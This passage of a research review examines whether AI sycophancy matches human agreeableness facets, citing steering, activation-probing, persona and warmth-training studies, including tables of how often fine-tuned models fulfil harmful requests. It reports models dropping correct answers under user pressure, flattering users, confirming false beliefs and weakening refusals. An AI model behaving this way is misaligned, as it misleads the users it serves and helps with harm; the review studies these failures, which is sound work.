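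In the main test, a model answered 44 questions as each of 26 characters, and GPT-4o judged the personality that the answers conveyed. Qwen3-4B got all five broad traits right for 2 characters without any description or steering. The number rose to 13 with a prompt that described the trait levels, 20 with steering, and 21 with both. But the judge scored only the broad traits. A compliance vector that also made the character more modest and generous could have done just as well, so the test doesn't show that steering can adjust one facet without changing the others.

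Even a feature for agreeableness as a whole may cover only part of the trait. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) strengthened an agreeableness feature they had found in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then did better on tasks involving anger management and ethical competence, and slightly worse on tasks that call for acting on one's own behalf.

In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), the same researchers tested their chosen agreeableness feature in that model on 500 agreeable sentences, drawn evenly from the six facets, and 500 disagreeable counterparts. It was active in 202 of the agreeable sentences and 45 of the disagreeable ones. Each facet supplied about 83 agreeable sentences, so a feature that responded to just three facets could be active in 202. The feature's activity was associated with expressions of empathy and compassion, which suggests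 that it represents sympathy better than yielding or modesty.

Steering also tends to affect a model's internal state more than what it writes. Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five traits that overlapped little. Adding the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but steering had limited influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override it.

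Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, asked Llama 3 8B and other models which Big Five trait a questionnaire statement measures, and altered the activity of the neurons most specific to one trait. For some traits, a classifier then detected the intended trait in the model's internal state more than 80% of the time. But the model's answer shifted to the intended trait at most about half the time, and often moved toward other traits. The task also only required models to identify traits, so it didn't test whether they behave in accordance with them.

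### The assistant's own conduct

Correlations between facets describe differences among many people, but an assistant is a single respondent. Finding out whether compliance and altruism go together in an assistant requires comparing many versions of it, such as the same model after different kinds of training. If training that made the model more compliant usually made it more altruistic too, the model would have the human pattern in the sense the hypothesis requires. Having one model play 406 characters also produces many cases, but a correlation across them shows how the model depicts characters and is little evidence of how training would change the model itself.

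On one account of training, the human pattern would carry over. A model first learns to continue text by every kind of writer, and so to imitate many kinds of people. Developers then reward some answers over others. According to this account, the model in effect infers what kind of person would give the rewarded answers, and that persona becomes the assistant. Bayes' rule describes the inference:

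P(persona | answers) ∝ P(persona) × P(answers | persona)

Suppose that developers reward both praise for users' plans and refusals of harmful requests. A kind flatterer might praise a given plan with a probability of 80% and refuse a given harmful request with a probability of 95%. For someone who flatters to gain favour, the figures might be 90% and 50%. If the two personas start out equally likely, one instance of praise and one refusal together favour the kind flatterer by

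(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.5) = 1.7 to 1

If each answer were independent evidence, ten such pairs would favour the kind flatterer by about 190 to 1. The probabilities are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how rewarding refusals could affect the apparent motive for the assistant's flattery. The assistant would also acquire the persona's other traits, including some that nobody had rewarded.

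The best evidence for this account, cited by Frising and Balcells, is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more widely. Such spillover is to be expected if a model adopts a whole character based on a few answers.

A rival account is that training strengthens separate habits with no common character behind them. The model would learn to praise plans because raters like praise, and to refuse requests for help with poisoning because developers reward refusal. Frising and Balcells attribute the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to changes in how OpenAI trained it on human feedback. That version is compatible with both accounts, because rewarding pleasant answers could have produced either a people-pleasing persona or only a habit of giving pleasant answers.

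Geng and colleagues found a sign that an assistant's own tendencies differ from those of the characters it plays. When they gave Qwen a negative trait without naming a character who had it, the model tended not to express the trait. It produced more usable answers when they included the name. Training had evidently left the assistant with a tendency that a trait word alone couldn't override, although this tendency could have come from a persona or from a separate habit of avoiding unpleasant text.

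Harada and Hamada found that neurons specific to agreeableness are already plentiful in the earliest layers of Llama 3. They suggest that this is another effect of training, in which chat models are rewarded for cooperative answers. But they examined only models that had already had this training, so they couldn't tell whether the neurons came from it or from ordinary text.

### Personality tests for models

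A personality questionnaire designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model, so giving one to assistants might not settle whether they carry the human pattern of traits. Zhang and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, describe a long-standing debate about whether language models have personalities at all. They cite Sühr and colleagues, who challenge the validity of these tests, and Serapio-García and colleagues, among those who justify adapting the tests to models.

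One problem is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The short IPIP scales for Morality, Cooperation and Modesty give high scores only for disagreeing with the statements, so a model that agrees readily will seem uncooperative. If it answers 4 out of 5 to all four Morality statements, it scores 8 out of 20 after researchers reverse its answers, while a model that answers 2 to each scores 16. A sycophantic model could get a very low score for compliance for this reason alone.

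Equal scores may also mean different things in a model and a person. The scores are comparable only if each statement loads about equally on the factor in models and in people. If a model's answers depend mainly on how the statements are worded, its total score doesn't measure a disposition.

People also tend to describe themselves favourably, and training that rewards pleasant answers could give a model the same bias. Tang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by rewriting their 44 general questions to describe concrete situations. When prompts stated the trait levels, Qwen3-4B produced a correct personality for 13 of the 26 characters on the general questions and 8 on the new ones, while Mistral 7B produced 11 on both. General questions may therefore sometimes overstate how well a prompt has worked.

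Evidence on the stability of scores is mixed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite studies in which each model has a stable profile and one in which a model's description of itself varies with the prompt. Both can be true if the researchers who found stable profiles used the same wording throughout. A profile that changes with the wording would be a poor basis for predicting how an assistant will treat its users.

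The most serious problem is that a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour. In emotion experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with a plain prompt expressed the intended emotion in 74.6% of its open-ended answers and chose it every time in a multiple-choice question about its current state. With one form of steering, the model expressed the emotion almost as often (72.7%) but chose it in only 1.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Anyone who relied on the multiple-choice answers would have concluded that the steering had failed.

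A similar gap seems to exist for personality, although traits are not emotions. *From Representations to Behaviors*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites research by Han and colleagues in which giving a model a persona changed how it described itself, but its behaviour in specific situations matched that description only weakly. An assistant might therefore describe itself as frank and still praise a hopeless business plan.

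Reading a model's internal state doesn't fully avoid this problem. Geng and colleagues tested their trait directions on quotations from 256 characters they hadn't used to build them, and compared the results with people's ratings of the characters. The typical correlation across traits was 0.33. The worst mismatches occurred for characters whose way of speaking differed from their nature. People rate Little John, Robin Hood's companion, as warm, but his blunt lines make him sound cold and self-interested. An assistant could produce the opposite error if its replies are sympathetic but leave out what the user needs to know.

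A better approach is to observe what a model does in realistic situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang and colleagues presented their model with users seeking advice, asked it to reason and choose an option, and discarded incoherent answers. Steering the five traits up or down changed the advice in the expected direction. Advising users is much closer to an assistant's ordinary work than filling in a questionnaire. The experiment shows that researchers can shift a model's conduct along a trait, but it doesn't show whether that trait organises the model's conduct without steering.

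### Which claim the hypothesis needs

The personality hypothesis requires the assistant's own conduct to follow the human pattern of traits at the level of facets. If training formed each habit separately, comparing the assistant with people would not help predict the side effects of training against sycophancy, even if models had learned the human pattern well from text.

This is currently the least supported of the three claims. A model may plausibly infer a persona from the answers it is rewarded for, and the wide effects of narrow training are evidence that it does. But those effects show only that some behaviours change together, and these may not be the behaviours that go together in people. The best facet-level work distinguishes sentences about different facets and judges the resulting characters on five broad traits. It doesn't compare assistants trained differently or measure whether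 their compliance, straightforwardness and altruism change together.

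## Which human trait assistant sycophancy resembles

Assistant sycophancy most resembles compliance, the NEO facet of yielding in conflict, but the resemblance covers only part of the behaviour. An assistant that drops a correct answer because the user objects is acting much as a compliant person would. When an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, its behaviour seems more like an extravert's enthusiasm or the flattery of someone low in sincerity. The case for compliance is indirect because nobody has compared sycophancy with the facets of agreeableness one by one.

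### Agreeable characters and agreement

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested whether models agree with users more when they play more agreeable characters. The study used 13 small open models and 275 short character descriptions, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers and a monk who prays all day for the relief of the world's suffering.

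Each model first rated how well 40 questionnaire statements described each character, which gave the character an agreeableness score from 0 to 1. It then answered 4,950 messages in character. Each message stated an opinion, for example that schools should abolish grades, and invited the model to agree. The model had to begin its answer by agreeing (scored 1), disagreeing (0), or partly agreeing or disagreeing (0.5).

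Nine of the 13 models agreed with users more when they played more agreeable characters. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, and between 0.22 and 0.80 in the other seven. It was negative in three models, most clearly in GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48). Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whatever character it played.

The correlation here can be high even when the difference in behaviour is small. In Llama, the more agreeable half of the characters had an average agreement score of 9.1%, compared with 1.0% for the other half. In GPT-OSS 20B the figures were 39.5% and 41.0%, a gap too small for users to notice. The abstract gives the largest effect as a d of 2.33, which the introduction attributes to SmolLM3 3B, but the tables give 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The tables are probably right, because the two halves differed by 0.052 in SmolLM3 and the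 standard deviation across characters was 0.12, which gives a d of about 0.43.

The comparison with the plain assistant is more awkward for the personality hypothesis. Without a character to play, Llama's agreement score was 36%. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less on average than the plain assistant did. The line that Shah and colleagues fitted to Llama's results is

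agreement = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

so a character with the highest possible agreeableness score would still reach only 24%. In that model, at least, the assistant's readiness to agree can't come simply from its resemblance to an agreeable character. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona anchors the model's behaviour. A simpler possibility is that a monk or a private equity partner has opinions of his own to disagree from, while a plain assistant has few.

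They multiply the change in agreement from the plain assistant by (1 + agreeableness) and call the result the "trait-truthfulness gap". When characters agree less than the assistant does, the more agreeable of two characters can appear more truthful even though both agreed equally often. For example, if two characters both lower agreement by 0.30, one with an agreeableness of 0.2 gets a gap of −0.36 and one with 0.8 gets −0.54. The plain agreement scores are easier to interpret.

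Agreement isn't always sycophancy, either. The monk may sincerely think that schools should abolish grades. To find out, Shah and colleagues would have needed to add a second user who wanted to keep grades and count the characters who agreed with both users.

The questionnaire is the main limitation in choosing between the traits. Its agreeableness score combines the IPIP scales for Trust, Altruism, Cooperation and Sympathy, and leaves out Morality and Modesty. Shah and colleagues report no results for single facets. The correlation could therefore come from Cooperation, which would point to compliance, or from Altruism and Sympathy, which would point to compassion. The models' existing answers could help settle this by showing whether Cooperation still predicts agreement among characters with equal Altruism and Sympathy scores. But no analysis of these data can show whether manipulative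 characters flatter users more, because the models never rated the characters on Morality.

Two of the 33 topics were illegal activities and users seeking revenge. Results for these two might have shown whether agreeable characters also approve of harm, but the paper doesn't report results by topic.

### Warmth and enthusiasm

People who read a sycophantic chatbot's messages tend to find it agreeable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* drew on 877 online raters in three studies. In the second study 291 people, and in the third 295, each read one conversation about a moral or personal problem. The chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Raters judged it on eight statements, which fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. They also rated its empathy, their trust in it, and its Big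 Five traits, with two statements per trait.

The table shows how these ratings correlated with sycophancy, with the second study before the slash and the third after it.

| Part of the scale | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Openness | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sycophancy | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.04 / −0.07 | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.24 | −0.08 / −0.11 |
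| Uncritical agreement | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.18 | −0.08 / −0.07 | −0.02 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.34 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.29 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.12 | −0.22 / −0.25 | −0.02 / −0.03 | 0.09 / −0.06 | −0.26 / −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.20 | −0.16 / −0.14 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.25 |

Of the Big Five traits, agreeableness had the strongest link with overall sycophancy, and neuroticism had none. Among the Chinese students in Kuang and colleagues' study, however, people-pleasing was clearly linked to neuroticism and had almost no link to agreeableness. Some of this difference must come from who did the rating. The students reported their own worries, but the chatbot's raters saw only its words, and an anxious people-pleaser can seem relaxed to others.

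Obsequiousness differs from the rest. Raters trusted an obsequious chatbot less and thought it less conscientious and no more empathetic. In the third study, they no longer found it more agreeable either. This is roughly how people regard a colleague who compliments the boss before asking for a rise. But the scale can't test insincerity directly, because the researchers dropped their statements about sincerity and naturalness after these gave erratic results in the first study.

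The chatbots' design accounts for part of these correlations. The researchers asked for agreement and flattery in the same instructions, so the two would correlate in the ratings even if they were separate in an ordinary assistant. A rater who has just watched a chatbot challenge somebody about a personal problem may well rate it as cold for that reason alone.

Extraversion comes second to agreeableness in the overall ratings, but it came first in a study of models' internal activations. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a direction for sycophancy with directions for the six HEXACO traits in four Llama and Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters each. They created 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for sycophancy and 200 for each trait. Like Geng and colleagues, they found each direction by a difference of means, subtracting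 the model's average activations for prompts low in the trait from those for prompts high in it. This cancels whatever the two kinds of prompt have in common.

They then compared directions by their cosine, the same calculation as the congruence coefficient that Cutler and Condon used for loadings. One multiplies the matching numbers in the two directions, adds up the products and divides by the product of the directions' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite.

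Sycophancy can look closer to extraversion than to agreeableness merely because the sycophantic prompts use livelier wording, such as more exclamation marks. Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, one for yielding to the user and one for lively wording. If the sycophantic prompts differed from the others by 1 in yielding and 2 in liveliness, the sycophancy direction would be (1, 2). Let agreeableness be (2, 0) and extraversion (0, 3). The cosine of sycophancy with agreeableness is then 2 / (√5 × 2) = 0.45, and with extraversion it is 6 / (√5 × 3) = 0.89, twice as high.

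Jain and colleagues found that sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Lively wording could explain the similarity to extraversion, and they say their examples need more varied language to separate the directions. They also report a notable similarity to Honesty-Humility, which they attribute to modesty. If that explanation is right, sycophancy resembled the high end of the trait, although people at the low end are the ones who flatter others to get what they want.

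These results are preliminary and cover only broad traits. Jain and colleagues also proposed five combinations of facets that might produce sycophancy, such as flexibility and liveliness with low fairness, but didn't test them. Each combination includes a facet of HEXACO agreeableness, so agreeableness has a larger role in their proposal than in their first measurement. They also didn't test whether adding or removing a direction changed the models' behaviour, so a model could have similar directions for extraversion and sycophancy without one influencing the other.

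### Giving in and giving praise

If an assistant agreed with false claims and praised users through the same internal process, one human trait might cover both. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the process is the same, using questions the models could already answer, such as 18 − 12. Agreeing with a user who claims the answer is 5 is false agreement, while agreeing with one who claims it is 6 is genuine. The researchers added praise, such as "You are brilliant", to some responses, whether right or wrong.

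They calculated a direction for each behaviour using the same difference of means. In the early layers of their main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represented the two quite differently. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

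Different directions could still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the models by adding one direction at a time to the activations and counted how often each behaviour occurred. The next table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for false agreement and praise.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
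|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The effect on the steered behaviour was always several times the largest side effect. As a further check, they erased one behaviour's directions from the activations altogether:

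h̃ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the directions found for that behaviour in nine sets of questions, adjusted to be at right angles to each other and of length 1. UUᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies along them. Erasing the directions for false agreement made it undetectable by the researchers' method, but erasing the praise directions did not affect its detection.

There is strong evidence that developers can change agreement and praise separately, but weaker evidence on how closely the two are linked in ordinary use. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise themselves and made it independent of whether the answer was correct, which made it more likely that they would find separate directions. They also tried questions about popular misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering. Steering was still selective on these questions,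 but less so. Because they don't invite praise, the evidence that praise is a separate behaviour comes mostly from the constructed examples.

In people, too, false agreement and praise can occur separately. A compliant person may give in without flattering anyone, and an ingratiating person may pay a compliment during a negotiation but refuse to change the price. So the two behaviors in an assistant needn't correspond to the same human trait.

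False agreement in these experiments also looks more like compliance than persuasion. The models gave the right answer when nobody offered a wrong one, and their later layers represented false and genuine agreement differently even when they gave the user's answer in both cases. A person who does this is going along with something they don't believe. But the difference in the layers may partly reflect that the user's claim is false, and have little to do with agreeing. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how false agreement relates to honesty and deception.

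Giving in to a user may also be separate from following instructions. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) measured both in ten small models, from their behavior rather than their self-descriptions. In one test, a user disputes the model's opinion over five messages, using polite disagreement, then confident contradiction, appeals to authority, emotional pressure and finally doubts about its competence. The models changed their stated opinions from 0% to 100% of the time. The other test measures whether the model obeys formatting rules that go against its usual habits. Jeong calls both compliance, but only the first resembles the NEO facet.

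Across the nine models trained to follow instructions, scores on the opinion test and the formatting test had a correlation of 0.002. This is consistent with the distinction between people who back down in quarrels and people who obey orders, but nine models are far too few to establish it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.67. Formatting scores also differed little in Jeong's pilot, ranging only from 0.87 to 0.95, which makes a low correlation likely even if the two tendencies are related. The opinion test results are more useful because they show that yielding varies widely among small models, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of chat assistants.

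### Affection, advantage and fear

People may please others to avoid conflict, spare them pain or win favour. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for comparable differences inside a model. They gave the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 a set of 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading quarterly results. The model responded as one of several characters. An affiliative character wanted harmony and reassurance, an ingratiating one agreed when it stood to gain, and a conflict-avoiding one feared a backlash. A balanced, honest character served as the baseline, and a fifth put accuracy first.

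The written answers were hard to tell apart. When GPT-4o-mini guessed which character had produced an answer, it was right 57.8% of the time across all five characters, against 20% for random guessing. For the three sycophantic characters, it was right 46% of the time, with 72% for the ingratiating character, 49% for the affiliative one and 19% for the conflict-avoiding one. It mistook the conflict-avoiding character for the affiliative one about half the time. The ingratiating answers stood out mainly because they contained more flattery. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same overall accuracy.

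A classifier trained on Gemma-2's activations, however, distinguished the three sycophantic characters and the baseline without error from layer 14 onward. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct modes of sycophancy, but the prompts alone could explain the result. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response, and every prompt for a given character contained the same paragraph describing it. The classifier only had to recognise which of four fixed paragraphs the prompt contained, and it might have done equally well if they had described four different hobbies. It also learned from about 3,000 labelled examples, while the judges worked from a rubric, so the comparison between activations and text was uneven.

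To meet this objection, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any character description. Twenty had a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, 20 offered recognition or promotion, 20 involved someone hostile, and 20 were neutral. At layer 18, a new classifier told the three kinds of pressure apart in 58 of 60 cases (96.7%). This result can't be due to the fixed paragraphs, but the triggers can still explain it, because a model has to distinguish a distressed person from an angry one just to follow the story. The activations again came from before the answer, so the classifier could have succeeded even if Gemma-2 had gone on to disagree with everyone.

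Training the classifier on the characters and then applying it to the scenarios is more informative. Applied directly, it did little better than guessing at most layers. After the researchers corrected for the overall difference between the two sets of activations, its accuracy reached 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemma-2 therefore represents a fearful character and a threatening situation in partly similar ways. The similarity might reflect a shared mode of agreement or only a shared subject, since both texts are about anger and its consequences. Researchers could test this by recording sycophantic and honest answers to the same threatening scenarios. If the classifier labeled both kinds of answer "conflict-avoiding" equally often, it would be detecting the threat and not the sycophancy.

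Jain and colleagues also suggest that training makes assistants avoid conflict by default. Among the sycophantic characters, the conflict-avoiding one had the activations closest to the baseline's in 84.7% of cases. But the baseline was itself a character instructed to be honest, so it isn't the ordinary assistant. The conflict-avoiding prompt also changed the baseline activations only slightly, and it may have been closest because it had the weakest effect. In wording, the baseline's answers were most often closest to the ingratiating character's.

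The activations therefore don't show that Gemma-2 has different motives for agreeing. Jain and colleagues don't claim that it feels warmth or fear, and they describe the names of the modes as convenient handles. Researchers could still test whether an assistant's behaviour changes with circumstances as it would if the assistant had motives. They could submit the same weak business plan on behalf of an angry user, a grieving user and a user who promises a top rating, and tell the assistant in half the cases that the user will never see its answer. If it praised the plan equally in every version, it would have a habit of praising and nothing that worked like a motive. If it praised the plan mainly for the grieving user, "compassion" would be a useful word for predicting its behaviour, but the result wouldn't be evidence of a feeling.

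The closest existing data come from the same Gemma-2 experiments. All three sycophantic characters were most sycophantic when someone flattered them or appealed to status, and least when someone recast the issue as a moral one. However, the scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.99. The model was also following instructions to be sycophantic, and an assistant without those instructions might respond quite differently.

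The way models become sycophantic is another reason to describe their sycophancy as behaviour rather than motive. A person who dreads rejection has that dread before a conversation begins, and it explains why they praise a friend's plans. A model may praise plans because human raters once rewarded answers that contained praise. In that case, the raters wanted approval or a pleasant exchange, and the model need not have acquired either wish. "Yielding" and "flattering" describe the model's answers accurately whether or not it did, while "afraid" and "ingratiating" add a claim about motive that no experiment so far supports.

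### Weighing the candidates

**Compliance** is the facet that best fits an assistant that gives in. The most common lapse in FIGS, abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, almost matches the facet's definition. Uncritical agreement was also more strongly linked to perceived agreeableness than to any other Big Five trait. In people, the tendency to give in goes with neuroticism, but chatbots seem to lack the anxiety, since neither the raters' judgments nor the HEXACO comparison showed anything similar. The NEO facet also covers holding back anger, which has no obvious counterpart in an assistant.

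**Compassion** is harder to assess. Raters saw more empathy in chatbots that agreed uncritically, but sympathetic phrases are easy to produce and don't show whether a chatbot agrees out of concern for the user. One would expect a concerned assistant to become more candid when the user has a lot to lose, though even compassionate people don't reliably do so. Jeong found no strong correlation between a model's compliance and the attention it spontaneously gave to relationships, but with nine models, only a correlation above about 0.67 would have been distinguishable from zero. A more direct test is to train a model to be warmer and then measure its sycophancy.

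**Low sincerity** best describes undeserved praise, since people who score low on sincerity give compliments they don't mean. It is also the most poorly tested trait. Shah and colleagues left out the Morality scale, the statements about sincerity dropped out of the Social Sycophancy Scale, and the 2025 comparison by Jain and colleagues used Honesty-Humility as a whole and seems to have found the opposite relationship. Low sincerity also implies that the flatterer wants something in return, which nobody has shown about an assistant. The trait may therefore resemble sycophancy only in the wording of the compliments.

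**Extraversion** probably describes an assistant's tone. The raters' impressions and the activations could both reflect lively writing, which is harmless in itself. An assistant can be enthusiastic without being sycophantic, for example when it cheerfully explains why a business plan will fail. Excitement was also the part of the scale that raters liked, so developers might keep it while reducing the rest.

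The fourth premise of the personality hypothesis, that assistant sycophancy matches the facet to which human people-pleasing belongs, is partly right. Assistants that give in to users behave like people who yield to avoid a clash, so the comparison with compliance is reasonable for agreement under pressure. But people also please others for reasons outside that facet, and assistants also praise users who haven't disagreed with them. For praise, researchers would first have to measure sincerity separately from modesty and lively wording, and then see which of them changes when an assistant's praise does.

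## What the human pattern predicts for training, and what experiments found

Training experiments suggest that a model can become more or less sycophantic with little change in how often it refuses plainly harmful requests, as long as the user doesn't urge it to comply. When the user does, a model trained to be sycophantic refuses less often. We would expect both results if assistant sycophancy resembles compliance, the agreeableness facet that describes yielding in conflict. Training for warmth makes models less accurate and more willing to confirm a user's false beliefs, but researchers disagree about whether it also weakens refusals.

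### Four predictions

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to stop praising weak business plans. What else changes depends on which human trait the praise resembles, if it resembles one at all:

| Human trait behind the sycophancy | Predicted effect of training | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, with altruism behind the refusals | Sycophancy and refusals can each change alone | Refusals keep changing whenever sycophancy does |
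| Politeness, which is also behind the refusals | Less sycophancy brings weaker refusals | Sycophancy falls and refusals hold |
| Compassion | More warmth brings more sycophancy and leaves refusals intact | Warmth rises without sycophancy, or refusals weaken |
| Insincerity | More sycophancy brings more deceit of other kinds | Sycophancy rises and lying doesn't |

The politeness prediction comes from DeYoung and colleagues' model, which groups deference and unwillingness to take advantage of people into one factor. An assistant that became less polite in this sense would be more willing to tell a user that his plan is poor, but also more willing to help him poison his partner. Extra compassion, however, shouldn't weaken refusals and might even strengthen them, because an assistant that can't bear to disappoint the user has a similar reason to protect the partner.

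Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested another idea, that some harmful answers come from eagerness to please. If so, reducing sycophancy should strengthen refusals, the opposite of what politeness predicts. The human evidence gives this idea some support, since the people who gave strong shocks on the French game show were yielding to the host.

More than one prediction could be right, because agreement and praise are largely separate inside models and may resemble different human traits.

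### A calculation with three facets

Human data can put numbers on some of these expectations. Suppose that compliance, altruism and straightforwardness each correlate with one another at 0.4, a round figure close to the estimates for people. If someone is one standard deviation above average in compliance, the best prediction is that they are 0.4 standard deviations above average in both altruism and straightforwardness. So if all we know about a person is that they give way easily, we should expect them to be slightly kinder and slightly more honest in their dealings than most people. Among people one standard deviation above average in compliance, altruism would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92, so about a third of them would still be less altruistic than average.

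Now suppose the same person is also one standard deviation below average in straightforwardness, like the friend who praises the café because he wants to manage it. The prediction has to combine the two facts:

altruism = b × compliance + b × straightforwardness

Compliance and straightforwardness have the same weight, b, because all the correlations are equal. The correlation of 0.4 between altruism and compliance comes partly from compliance itself and partly from the straightforwardness that tends to accompany it, so b + 0.4b = 0.4, and b = 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29. Predicted altruism is therefore 0.29 − 0.29 = 0, which is average.

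Using unequal correlations gives nearly the same result. With the earlier estimates of the NEO correlations, the weights become 0.32 for compliance and 0.25 for straightforwardness, and predicted altruism is 0.08 above average. However, few people are this high on one facet and this low on the other, so the prediction is based on few real cases.

The calculation gives a mild reason to expect kindness from an assistant whose only sycophancy is dropping correct answers under pressure. If the assistant also resembles an insincere flatterer, the human pattern gives no reason to expect more kindness than average, and the assistant's refusals to do harm need another explanation, such as direct training to refuse.

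### From differences between people to changes in one model

The main objection is that the correlations describe differences between people, while training changes a single model. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms, but adding a bedroom to a house doesn't add a bathroom.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each facet score is the sum of two parts:

facet = √0.4 × g + √0.6 × u

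Here g is a general tendency that all three facets share, and u is the part specific to one facet. Any two facets then correlate at √0.4 × √0.4 = 0.4, as before. If a training method raised g enough to increase compliance by one standard deviation, altruism would increase by the same amount. If it raised only the part specific to compliance, altruism wouldn't change. The human correlation is compatible with either result and with anything in between. The correlation is 0.4 because unusually compliant people are usually that way partly because of g and partly because of u, and a training method needn't raise the two in the same proportions.

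The objection is weaker if training works by making the model adopt a different persona. Switching personas is like replacing one person with another, and human correlations describe differences between people. Questionnaires can't show how training works, so testing the predictions requires experiments in which researchers change one trait and measure the others.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran the experiment most directly relevant to compassion. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validating language but the same content. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

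The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before warmth training, they got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6) and the smallest on general knowledge (4.9). When users stated a false belief, for example that London is the capital of France, the increase was 11 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for the plain questions.

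Sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, because errors rose by about 7 points even when the user had expressed no belief to agree with. The compassion prediction doesn't explain the rest, since nothing in the human data suggests that kinder people know less about medicine. The warm replies were shorter, so the warm style may have crowded out part of the answer, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

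The effects of users' emotions are better evidence of which trait is involved. Ibrahim and colleagues gave some questions an extra sentence in which the user expressed an emotion. Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points, while anger made no significant difference. A model that gave way to avoid a clash should have done worst with angry users, so the wider gap with sad users fits compassion better. But a sad message also calls for more of the sympathetic style that the warm models had learned, so they might have made these errors without anything like a wish to spare the user pain.

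On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals, which matches the compassion prediction. The choice of training data may have helped preserve refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. The models were therefore trained on examples of refusing in a friendly tone. A company that trained a companion chatbot only on affectionate conversations could get a different result.

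To check whether training itself caused the errors, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The effect ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested only two models this way, and the journal version strengthens the evidence by adding GPT-4o. The researchers also used the system prompt to tell three of the original models to be warm, and found similar but smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy.

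The experiment is good evidence that a friendly, validating style reduces accuracy. It is weaker evidence about compassion, because the researchers' instructions for warmth included validating language. Validation is close to sycophancy, so a model trained on replies that express sympathy without validation might have stayed more accurate.

### Warmth without giving way

Cheung and Yang found less stable refusals in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which repeated the warm rewriting with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training, two of the four fulfilled a larger share of harmful requests than before. Cheung and Yang also trained the models on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of sympathetic conversations, and on conversations in which the user is disagreeable. The table shows how many of 300 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

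| Training data | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

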